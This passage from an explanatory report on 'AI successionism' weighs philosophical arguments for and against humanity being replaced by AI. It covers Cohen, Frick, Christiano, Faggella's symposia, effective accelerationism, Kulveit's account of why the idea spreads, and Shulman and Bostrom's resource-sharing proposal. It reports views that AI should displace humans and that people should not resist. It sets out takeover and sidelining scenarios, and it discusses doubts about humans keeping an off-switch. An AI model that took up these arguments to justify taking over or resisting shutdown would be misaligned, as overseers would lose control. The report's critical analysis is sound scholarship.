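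Cohen's bias isn't absolute, however, since he allows a sufficiently better replacement as long as we regret what we lose. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far this conservative truth should guide us when it conflicts with other truths. This omission is serious if the replacement is a utopia lasting millions of years.

Another problem, which Bader (2013) points out in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, is that if a thing has extra value because it exists, its replacement gains extra value as soon as it arrives. Suppose humanity has a value of 60, plus 10 for already existing, and an artificial civilisation would have a value of 65. We should keep humanity, because 70 is more than 65. But if someone replaces us anyway, the artificial civilisation gains its own 10 and reaches 75. We would dread the replacement beforehand and be glad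 of it afterwards, even though neither civilisation's own qualities had changed.

Cohen could reply that we have to choose from our present position, when only humanity exists. Bader thinks it would be better to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra value. This fits humans particularly well, because most people already believe that you can't justify getting rid of a person by producing a happier one, and nobody reaches that belief by adding extra value to her welfare. But that status protects living individuals, and it's less clear that a species has one of its own if it dies out without anybody being harmed.

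The bias might also depend more on a thing's history than on its existence. Pugh and colleagues think that if Michelangelo had only just finished *Eve* when he had a better idea that needed the same stone, destroying it would be much easier to accept than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that even someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve things because we are attached to them and losing them hurts. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) supports Cohen's view with a new example, called Mirrored Histories, but argues that his own examples fail to support it over the standard views.

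The case against AI successors depends on what justifies preferring humans. If it is membership in our species, no machine can ever qualify. If it is our history, a successor that treated human history as its own past would preserve part of what we value. If it is our attachment to humanity, that case would weaken as people stopped minding being replaced, which could happen within a few generations of growing up with machines.

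Cohen wants to conserve what is valuable, so his argument doesn't support racists who claim to conserve the character of an all-white town. There is nothing valuable in keeping people out because of their skin colour. The town's old church and dialect may be worth keeping, and black residents can help to keep them.

### Frick on the value of humanity itself

Johann Frick's argument in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) depends less on loyalty. He compares two reasons for ensuring humanity's survival. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, which would favour Shiller's machines if they could live more happily and in greater numbers. The other, which Frick develops, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. We respond properly to that value by sustaining humanity, much as we would protect a great work of art or a wonder of nature.

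In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Frick with Cohen because both treat humanity as something to conserve. He notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, so many people think the deaths can't be all that makes extinction terrible. Frick can explain what else is lost without claiming that we ought to create as many happy people as possible. His view should appeal to the many Americans in Schubert and colleagues' study who saw little gain in adding one more happy person to the world.

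Frick also has an easier answer to the charge of racism. You don't need to belong to something to see its final value. People who will never see a blue whale want blue whales to exist, and a wise extraterrestrial could want humans to exist for the same reason. So Frick's argument doesn't depend on favouring our own group. A racist who claimed final value for his race would have to show that it has such value apart from the languages, music and traditions that anyone can learn, and I don't see how he could.

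Shiller's token humans are a harder problem for Frick. If a species is worth preserving, a few thousand members might be enough, so humans could live in a reserve while machines had the rest of the planet. Frick's best answer is that much of humanity's value, unlike a rare beetle's, lies in a civilisation whose members argue, make discoveries and decide what to do next. A few thousand people in the care of machines could do very little of that. But an artificial civilisation could do all those things too, so by this reasoning it would also have final value. Frick can still say that losing humanity would be a real loss, as losing *Hamlet* would be even if someone wrote a better play, but he can't say that nothing could outweigh it.

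### Which successors would be worth having

If humanity's value can in principle be outweighed, the quality of the successors matters. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, asked when an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what its operators want, would still be a good successor. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he noted a common intuition that we should wish our AI descendants well "whatever they choose to do", but he didn't share it. People who feel this way compare AIs to our children, and he thought it just as accurate to compare them to corporations. Few people would feel a parent's pride in an automated soft-drinks company that spread through the galaxy pursuing some strange version of profit.

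Christiano did think some unaligned successors could be good, and he gave an example he called implausible. Suppose we simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We test whether its members are "nice", meaning roughly that in our position they would hand over to a civilisation like themselves rather than risk extinction. If they pass, we show them the real world and give them control. He was appealing to the golden rule. One reader objected that we would trust these people only because we expected to share many of their values, which makes them aligned with us. That's true in the everyday sense of "aligned", but they still wouldn't be trying to do what we wanted.

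Christiano also thought that what a successor wants matters far more than what it feels. Shiller assumes that designers could give artificial creatures wonderful lives, but once the creatures were in charge, those lives might not stay wonderful if the creatures didn't care about anyone's happiness. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues, more optimistically, that unaligned AIs needn't be worthless by utilitarian standards. It suggests that people assume otherwise because they picture an AI that only makes paper clips.

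Alexander hopes that admirers of AI successors are thinking about what those successors would be like. Consciousness matters most to him, since a universe without it might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals instead of one hive mind, and he wants them to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even an AI built only to make paper clips would study some physics, but he suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work, so an AI designed ruthlessly for one goal might have no music.

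Nothing on Alexander's list requires a human body. He thinks he could call a galaxy of robots basically fine if they had political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art as baffling to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. But he doesn't think successors like these will appear by default, so he and Shiller disagree more about what to expect than about what would be valuable.

Vox calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists, based on the idea that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. In the article's view, the usual defence of humanity is inadequate because it relies on fixed traits that make us unique, whereas farming has already reshaped our jaws and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls that older view "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she takes from the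 Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that humans have no finished nature and have to keep making themselves. On this view, people can embrace great changes and still refuse to be replaced, because they are protecting their part in deciding what to become.

This improves on a humanism that would forbid any change to the species, and it explains what would be wrong with life in Shiller's token communities. But it doesn't refute him. He only needs to claim that machines could have better lives, and those lives would be valuable to the machines themselves, whether or not they were valuable to the cosmos. That gives anyone who cares about other minds some reason to want such machines to exist, though it doesn't oblige her to care about them as much as she cares about her own grandchildren.

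### Ending humanity without its consent

The claim about consent is the easiest to defend because it holds even if preferring humans is a bias. If a happier family would get more out of your house than you do, they still have no right to throw you out, and accusing you of prejudice against happy people doesn't give them one. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. Shiller wants humanity to end but doesn't want anyone to force it to.

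That rules out conquest, however wonderful the conquerors, and it rules out Williams's aliens unless people agree to go. It also means a lab can't justify risking everyone's lives by saying its AI would be a worthy heir.

But it hardly applies if people freely choose to have fewer children until no humans are left, because nobody has taken anything from them. Someone who finds that future sad can still appeal to loyalty or to the value of humanity itself, but these are reasons to persuade people to have children, not to force them.

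## Why some people welcome AI succession, and what psychological explanations prove

Shiller hopes that humanity will one day choose to let machines replace it. Some people already favour this, and a few of them build AI for a living. Critics have offered psychological explanations for their enthusiasm, just as Hanson explained the fear of AI as "othering".

### The Worthy Successor symposia

In 2025 Faggella, an AI market researcher, held gatherings on his idea of a "worthy successor" in San Francisco and New York. The San Francisco gathering was in a $30 million mansion. According to Futurism's Victor Tangermann, Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that his guests included founders of AI companies valued at $100 million to $5 billion and most of the important philosophers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is Faggella's own description of his event, so he may have overstated the guest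 list. He said he organised it because people at the big labs know that AGI will probably end humanity but don't talk about it.

The New York symposium was held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that the audience included people from think tanks that shape US government AI policy, as well as the lab staff. The organisers let Vox's reporter attend on condition that she named only the keynote speakers. Faggella described humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked why AI shouldn't take over if it could spread the flame further. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He added that only a select group of people would make it through.

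The rule about names suggests that some guests expected trouble if the public learned their views. A lab employee who publicly said we shouldn't resist being displaced by AI would embarrass a company that promises its AI will serve people. Other believers speak openly. According to Truthdig, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), says that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist.

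Even public statements can be hard to interpret. Musk, who defended humanity against Page, wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found the post terrifying. But Musk didn't say what should happen to humanity after the handover. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in 2017 for a future he hoped to avoid by merging with machines.

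### Effective accelerationism

Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name Based Beff Jezos. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the movement's main claims: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to run a technological society, human wants are infinite, and intelligence and energy use should increase each other without limit.

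Someone could believe all of that and still want humans to stay in charge. Verdon bases his case for looking beyond humans on physics. He argues that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder), so futures where this happens more are more likely. One goal of e/acc is to speed this up. Vox quotes him as saying the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

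Even if Verdon is right about the physics, we can't infer from it what we should do. A forest fire releases a lot of stored energy and produces entropy very quickly, but that isn't a reason to start one.

Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) describes tech leaders' beliefs about the future as an eschatology, the part of a religion that deals with the end of the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a church devoted to worshipping a "Godhead" based on AI.

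According to Vox, the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Vox treats such support as a sign that successionism is gaining influence, but an investor may just want fast growth and less regulation. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen writes that people will always be the masters of technology, which is close to the opposite of successionism.

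### How common the view is in AI labs

Pollsters don't seem to have asked developers about AI successors either. One AI safety researcher guessed in 2024 that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. These colleagues weren't a random sample, and people may say things they wouldn't act on. But even 1% could matter if it included people who run large projects.

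The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI labs off the record. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some influential people don't care whether humans stay in control, or would prefer that AIs took over. Sun calls this view "successionist-lite". One man told her he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show in the future. Another was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. But Sun doesn't think the view is common in the labs.

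It is easy to mistake resignation for approval. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a big lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people because he saw no other option. He said he didn't prefer this outcome, but it was better than everyone dying. Teslo found this kind of thinking common in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks. In this report's terms, the developer expected sidelining and was trying to accept it.

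Any count of successionists also depends on how the term is defined. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out people who reject AI successors but hope to become digital beings themselves. Torres expects biological humans to die out in that future too, because posthumans would have no reason to keep them. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that much of the AI safety community, which works to prevent conquest by AI, would accept humanity's replacement by a good enough AI.

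The closest survey evidence is about whether to build AI that has subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, people rated the statement that developers should never build such systems, on a scale from −2 (disagreement) to 2 (agreement). The public agreed slightly, with an average of 0.20, while AI researchers disagreed, averaging −0.70. But the researchers were barely in favour of trying to build them, at 0.06, and opposing a permanent ban on conscious machines does not imply wanting them to replace humans.

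### Kulveit's account of why the idea spreads

In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit published *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people close to AI development might come to welcome being replaced by it. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly discusses why it would spread whether or not it was true.

Kulveit's explanation begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash. He treats the brain as a machine for making predictions, so beliefs that predict different things put it under strain, and ideas that relieve the strain are attractive. If many people feel the same strain, they will try out and pass on different combinations of old ideas. The most comforting combinations will tend to spread, so an ideology can form without anyone inventing it on purpose.

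Kulveit lists five sources of tension around AI:

- **Guilt about building it.** Many developers know the arguments that AI could end in disaster and are speeding it up anyway, but they want to think of themselves as good people.
- **Sadness at becoming obsolete.** People value their skills and achievements, which better machines might make pointless.
- **Dread of catastrophe.** A future without anything of value is so painful to think about that people look for reasons to doubt it or see it differently.
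- **Fear of being on the wrong side of history.** If AI seems certain to win, people feel pressure to support it.
- **Faith in progress.** Technology has improved life for centuries, which is hard to square with the claim that the next big invention could kill everyone.

Together these favour a story in which AI developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit expects the pressure to grow as AGI gets closer, and to be strongest for people who work on AGI or know someone who does.

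Successionism is only one way to relieve the tension, and he admits it's less common. A developer can also tell herself that the risk is small, or that it's better for responsible people to build AGI first. Some people seem able to live with the tension. Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, calls what is happening inside AI systems "inherently very scary", because nobody can fully explain or predict it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds such systems, but he has not concluded that humans should make way for them.

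Successionism can draw on ideas and feelings that already exist. Some make humanity look bad, which makes losing it seem less sad. Examples are guilt about what people have done to animals and the environment, and Faggella's remark that it would be a dumb ending for life on Earth if "dumb apes" ran it forever. Others raise the status of AI by calling it our child or by comparing loyalty to humans with racism. A developer who sees AI as a child can think of herself as a parent instead of a danger to everyone's family.

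Another group of ideas makes AI succession look inevitable. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil which says that the only choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. If that's true, nobody is to blame for joining in. Kulveit also finds echoes of Italian fascism in the celebration of speed and of the strong replacing the weak. His example is the Andreessen manifesto, which fits poorly because it wants humans to stay dominant.

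Chatbots could also spread these ideas. Kulveit argues that a chatbot character claiming to be conscious can win protection and attention from its users, who then have a reason to believe in AI rights. AI companies create the opposite pressure by training their products to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. He doesn't know which pressure is stronger.

### What his critics said

Kulveit's account is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it. One commenter doubted that successionists feel the sadness or fear he describes. Perhaps their faith in progress stops them from ever thinking seriously about the downsides, in which case they have no tension to relieve. Sun's contact who wondered what AIs would do in a thousand years sounds curious rather than troubled, though one conversation isn't conclusive.

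The account predicts that developers who take the risk of catastrophe seriously will be more supportive of AI succession than people who know the same arguments but work elsewhere. A survey could test this, but researchers would need to question developers before they join a lab and again a few years later, because people who already like the idea of AI successors may be more likely to take the job.

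The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Kulveit was analysing his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Ngo thought someone could write a similar essay about belief in AI risk, and he saw Kulveit's essay as a new weapon in a fight between two camps that already psychoanalyse each other. He would have preferred Kulveit to give a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then reply to successionism, and only then explain its appeal.

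Others suggested how that mirror-image essay might go. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's idea that people enjoy feeling they have secret knowledge about something enormously important. Another wondered whether he found it comforting to think disaster was very likely, because more bad news would then hardly hurt and failing to prevent the disaster would be less his fault. So people who fear AI could also be choosing a belief because it comforts them.

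Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom and had notes for an essay on it, but that others had already covered the subject well for the same readers. He accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. That admission is damaging because it means the weakening is not evidence that the ideology was false.

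He had a better answer to a commenter who thought that many successionists had reasoned their way to the view. He said that questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find impressive arguments for almost anything, and will tend to pick those that suit their existing beliefs. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he described. Shiller is a philosopher, but he endorses only voluntary replacement, so he may not be an exception.

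### When an explanation weakens a belief

An explanation of why someone holds a belief weakens that belief only if the person has no independent reason to hold it and the cause would have produced it whether or not it was true.

Suppose a mother thinks her son is the best violinist in his school. She loves him and would probably think so however he played, so her opinion is weak evidence of his skill. But if judges who listened from behind a screen gave him first prize, she has a good reason for her belief, and her love no longer matters. If there was no competition, we don't know how well he plays, but her love still doesn't show that he plays badly.

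The causes of a belief can also depend partly on whether it is true. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose 30% of lab researchers would come to welcome succession whether it was good or terrible. Their approval would then be no evidence that it is good. If only 10% would welcome it in the terrible case, their approval would be three times as likely if succession were good, and the rest of us should give it some weight.

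The commenter who defended successionists' reasoning appealed to process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He described it as a theory of what makes beliefs true, but even a reliable process can sometimes produce a false belief. Still, he was right to worry that if a comforting motive were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to reject almost every belief.

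### Fear of out-groups

The demographic experiments showed that people can feel threatened by a change that does them no physical harm. So if someone's only reason to think AI is dangerous is that AI successors make her uneasy, she has weak evidence. Her unease could still be a response to something real, since the Québécois worried less about threats they could prevent.

But some reasons to fear AI don't depend on anyone's feelings about robots, such as Carlsmith's doubts about AIs' values and about the protection of the law. Those doubts may be mistaken, but a study of prejudice can't show that they are.

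It's also unclear how the test applies to wishes. If a grandmother wants her grandchildren's grandchildren to inherit the Earth, her wish can't be false in the way a forecast can. Evolution may explain why she loves her family, but that doesn't give her a reason to stop. The same is true of a successionist who finds the thought of vast, strange minds beautiful. Hanson's explanation of the fear can't prove that either of them wants the wrong thing.

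### Builders' self-justification

Successionists' motives matter more when other people rely on their word. A developer who needs to believe that her work is good has a motive to welcome AI successors whether or not those successors would be good. If a hundred developers share that motive, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a hundred independent people would be. So the rest of us shouldn't be reassured that some of the people who know most about AI are calm about being replaced by it. Knowing how the systems work doesn't make them experts on whether humanity is worth keeping.

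Psychological explanations don't refute the arguments for succession, because anyone can check those arguments. Shiller's premises are true or false whatever his motives for accepting them. A commenter on Kulveit's essay made a different argument. He said that if people are likely to destroy themselves anyway with some other invention, building powerful AI at least gives some kind of intelligence a chance of surviving. This depends on a grim forecast about humans, but he pointed out that he didn't work in AI, so guilt about building it can't be his reason for believing the argument.

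Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if this justified whatever form happens if nobody prevents it. For example, Shiller's argument for a gradual, voluntary replacement doesn't excuse a company that is racing to build a system it can't control. A developer who thinks it does is probably influenced by her own interests.

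### The wish to be on the winning side

The belief that AI will take over is separate from the belief that it should. The wish to join the winners can't explain the first belief very well, because people need some idea of who will win before they can pick a side. Whether AI will take over depends on what the technology can do and on whether governments and companies stop it.

The wish is a much better explanation for the second belief. Inevitability gives that belief no independent support, so a successionist needs some other reason to think that AI should win. Every patient will eventually die, but doctors don't conclude that they should side with the disease. The developer Teslo met didn't make this mistake, because he thought rule by AI was inevitable but didn't claim to prefer it.

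People who resist AI can want to be on the winning side too, and which side looks like it's winning depends on the people around them. Sun says "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley, and she thinks this discourages young people from working on safety. But at some American college graduations, students have booed AI. A student who boos because everyone around her does has no better reason for her opinion than a young engineer who laughs at doomers to fit in at work.

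## Whether replacement by AI could be unthreatening

People who resist AI successors don't all fear the same thing. A taxi driver may fear for his income, while his sister hates the thought that nobody will speak their language in a thousand years. A change that reassured one of them could leave the other just as upset, so it helps to split the threat into six parts:

- Death or injury: the change kills or hurts people.
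- Loss of livelihood: people can no longer earn or otherwise secure what they need.
- Loss of a say: people can no longer affect the decisions that shape their future.
- Loss of a distinct role: nobody needs humans for anything in particular.
- A broken line of continuity: whatever comes next doesn't carry on what people cared about.
- A successor without value: whatever comes next has no life worth having.

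In psychologists' terms, losing safety, income or a say in decisions is a realistic threat, while losing a distinct role or continuity is mostly a symbolic one. A successor without value fits neither category, because a galaxy of unconscious machines would be a waste even if no humans had ever lived in it.

People can lose their say to different degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises 2024 work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three ways AI could disempower people. AI could dominate them by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them so that they can't get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People would be disenfranchised in this way even if AIs kept them comfortable and never ordered them about.

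### What each kind of replacement leaves behind

The table shows which losses come with each of the six cases of replacement.

| Case | Death or injury | Livelihood | A say | Distinct role | Continuity | Successor without value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conquest** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Possible |
| **Dwindling** | No | Possible | Possible | Gradually | Depends what people pass on | Possible |
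| **Handover** | No, if the AIs keep their side | No, if the AIs keep their side | Yes | Yes | Less, if the AIs share our values | Possible |
| **Uploading** | Disputed | For those who stay behind | For those who stay behind | Partly | Little | Only if the copies aren't conscious |
| **Sidelining** | Not necessarily | Depends on the AI | Yes | Probably | No, people live on | Possible |
| **Orphaned machines** | Yes, but AI isn't the cause | Nobody is left to lose it | Nobody is left to lose it | Nobody is left to lose it | Probably | Possible |

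Death is the easiest part of the threat to remove, because only conquest requires AI to hurt anyone. The loss of a say is the hardest, because a successor almost by definition takes the leading place in the world from humans. A kind successor can make that loss painless, but it can't give people back the power to decide without ceasing to be the successor.

Replacement comes closest to being unthreatening if the human population simply dwindles. If people go on governing themselves until the end, and each of them is free to have children, nobody has to lose their life, income or vote. The remaining worries are about what happens afterwards. But eight million humans among billions of AIs would find it hard to keep control of much, so they could be sidelined long before the last person died.

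Uploading divides people. Torres says that most of the Silicon Valley thinkers who want posthumans to take over want those posthumans to be transformed humans. Someone who has uploaded may feel that humanity has triumphed. Her neighbour who declined has to live among minds that could think at least thousands of times faster than people do, according to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through almost three years in a day. It's hard to see how the neighbour could compete with them in any argument, let alone an election.

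Concerns about continuity and about losing a distinct role may also differ more than they seem to. Teslo complains that people who expect AI to take over have almost no satisfying account of how humans would stay useful to one another. They probably wouldn't, if being useful means being the best at something. But a child performing in a school play wants her father in the audience, even if someone else would pay closer attention. Roles like his survive the arrival of better machines, at least until people start to prefer the machines' company.

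### Faggella's worthy successor

Whether a successor's existence has value depends more on the kind of AI than on how it takes over. Faggella's idea of a worthy successor addresses the kind of AI. By his definition, quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, a worthy successor would have more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "subsequently" more moral value.

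Faggella looks for two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a term from biology that literally means self-making. A living cell is autopoietic because it keeps producing its own parts. Faggella extends the word to cover a mind that keeps developing new powers and finding new kinds of value. He also talks about "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively takes to mean the spark of life. Shapiro used to believe that humanity was a stepping stone to machines, but he now disagrees.

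Requiring a successor to be conscious rules out automated factories that keep running with nobody to enjoy anything, and requiring autopoiesis rules out a mind that finds one pleasant experience and repeats it forever. But these traits don't guarantee a good successor. A conscious mind can be wretched or cruel, and a mind that keeps acquiring new powers is more dangerous to anyone in its way.

The word "subsequently" in the definition also implies that greater moral value follows from greater capability, which few people accept about humans. For example, being more capable than their patients doesn't make surgeons' lives worth more.

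Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, sets a simpler condition, which gives Faggella's interview its title, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Consciousness might well be necessary before anyone should consider stepping aside, but it can't be sufficient, just as being happier than you wouldn't give another family a right to your house.

The larger problem is that neither trait concerns how the successor treats people. A conscious, endlessly inventive mind could still conquer humanity. Faggella told Sutner and his co-host that humanity would probably "fade out" not long after AI matched human abilities. He doubted people would have much control over this, but hoped they could arrange "a nice way of bowing out". His criteria therefore address one of the six parts of the threat, and the other five depend on luck or other people's plans.

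In Faggella's interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith says he hopes that the successor will be a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a set of tools for thinking more clearly about what is good. This would remove most of the threat, but if people are still in charge of the tools, AI hasn't replaced them.

### Slow change, guarantees and a way back

Another condition is that the change should be slow and voluntary. A slow pace helps most with livelihoods. If careers in a trade last 45 years, it could stop hiring today and disappear in 45 years without anyone being dismissed. Young people who had hoped to enter it would be disappointed, but they would have time to choose something else.

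Whether a slow change is also voluntary depends on what happens to those who refuse. A firm may be free to refuse AI but then go bankrupt because its rivals use it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who has noticed that organisations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goal was. They may make each of those decisions voluntarily without anyone having chosen the overall result.

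Another condition is that everyone alive has a guaranteed income and legal protection, and that nobody is forced to upload or die early. This would remove the threats of death and poverty if people could rely on it. While humans hold power, they can enforce the guarantee. After AIs take over, people would depend on the AIs' willingness to honour it, because the AIs would control the police who enforce the law.

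Nobody can be certain what AIs will want, so it would help if replacement could be reversed. If the human population dwindles, people have centuries in which to change their minds and have more children. Giving up control is harder to undo, since the AI may be able to stop anyone who tries.

Sutton questions whether we should want this power. Slashdot quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He's right that switching off a conscious mind could be a kind of killing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a related argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm that self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery.

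People can take power back from someone without killing or enslaving them. A board that dismisses a chief executive takes away only the job. Parents can't switch their child off, but that doesn't mean they have to make the child an absolute ruler for life. An AI could hold an office that people could remove it from, and keep its existence and rights when they did.

If humans can always cancel a handover to AI, however, they still have final authority and haven't yet been replaced. Reversibility can make a trial period much less frightening, but the fear would be reasonable again once the handover became permanent.

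Some people would accept that day. Teslo uses "handover" to mean a future in which people live on in comfort while AI decides where civilisation goes. This is closer to sidelining by agreement than to the handover in the table. By her reading, Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that it was.

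Mowshowitz doesn't like the idea, but apart from not building superintelligence, he thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He thinks people could stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. But Mowshowitz reads him as saying that this won't work on the current path and would need a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

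### Sharing the world instead of giving it up

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans and digital minds could both do very well. They start with a possible being they call a super-beneficiary, which is far more efficient than any human at turning resources into well-being. It might need few resources to run, think very fast, or feel pleasures more intense than ours. If such beings existed, anyone who cared only about total welfare would want them to have all the resources.

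Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing up the future:

- humans get 100% of resources
- super-beneficiaries get 100%
- super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who only wants to maximise welfare, this is 99.99% as good as the best possible outcome. They think it might also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view, because advanced AI could make the world so rich that a tiny share would be a fortune. They therefore argue that both sides should prefer the compromise to a gamble on getting everything.

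The compromise of leaving humans 0.01% of the economy depends heavily on timing. The world economy produces a little over $110 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is about $11 billion, or less than $1.50 per person. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share matched today's total output. This would take about 310 years at 3% annual growth, or a little over 13 years if the economy doubled every year. The compromise would be fatal if it began too early, so the human share would have to start close to 100% and fall only as the total grew.

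Keeping the bargain stable is a harder problem, because ordinary principles of fairness could undo it. Suppose a tax funds a basic income for eight billion people. If 72 billion digital minds also qualify, everyone's payment falls to a tenth. Distributing the money according to how much each recipient benefits would be even worse for humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If each mind also has a vote, the digital majority can rewrite the tax system and the property laws.

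This could become a practical question fairly soon. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they feel anything. His uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules we would accept if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit it. If people could copy themselves, a person might have to share one vote with all the copies, so someone who made 999 copies would gain no influence. Applying such rules to digital minds wouldn't be prejudice, because they would bind anyone with the same abilities.

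But limits on copying only address the number of digital minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ways in which digital minds' claims could outweigh ours. A billion ordinary minds might have stronger claims than we do because there are so many of them, or a single extraordinary mind might have a stronger claim than any human. A population limit wouldn't help with the extraordinary mind. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom discuss, would avoid the problem by not creating beings with such strong claims.

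To keep the bargain going, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and will design later minds to want the same. That might work, but human safety would then depend on what AIs want, just as it would with a guarantee after succession.

They also compare the protection of humans to the way societies support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The rhinos and the royals are well protected, but the rhinos have no influence on conservation policy and the royals have very little power. Humans who held 0.01% of an enormous economy could likewise be extremely comfortable, but they would lose their say unless they also kept control of the institutions that protected them. Sharing the world is therefore far less effective at removing the threat of lost control than at removing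 the other threats.

### Loyalty to the living and loyalty to the species

A promise to look after everyone alive would satisfy some defenders of humanity but not others, because caring about living people is different from caring about humanity's survival. A nurse may be devoted to her patients, family and friends without caring much whether humans exist in ten thousand years, while a man with few friends may care a great deal about it.

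They could rank the cases in opposite orders. The nurse has little to fear from a gentle dwindling, but she would hate to see people around her lose their independence. The man might prefer sidelining, since a human population under AI rule would still exist and might recover its freedom. Scheffler would say the nurse depends on later generations more than she realises, because she takes their existence for granted in some of her own projects.

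Loyalty to people alive today can justify taking more risk than loyalty to the species. An AI might have a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of curing ageing. Without it, nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. Someone who cared only about people alive today might take the gamble, especially if her friends were old. If she were loyal to the species instead, she would rather wait a few generations while the AI was made safer, even though everyone she knew would die in the meantime.

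This helps explain how people can sincerely accuse each other of not caring about humanity. It also means that nobody can make replacement acceptable to everyone just by protecting individuals, as Shiller tries to do in his plan for a comfortable extinction.

### What consent would require

Nobody can give up humanity's place on behalf of everyone else by deciding that it's for the best. Doctors' standards for consent are a reasonable place to start. A patient has to understand what will happen, be free from pressure and have a real option to refuse. Each of these conditions would be hard to meet in a decision about succession. Nobody can describe life under superintelligence with much confidence, and someone who hears that AI will win anyway is under pressure to agree.

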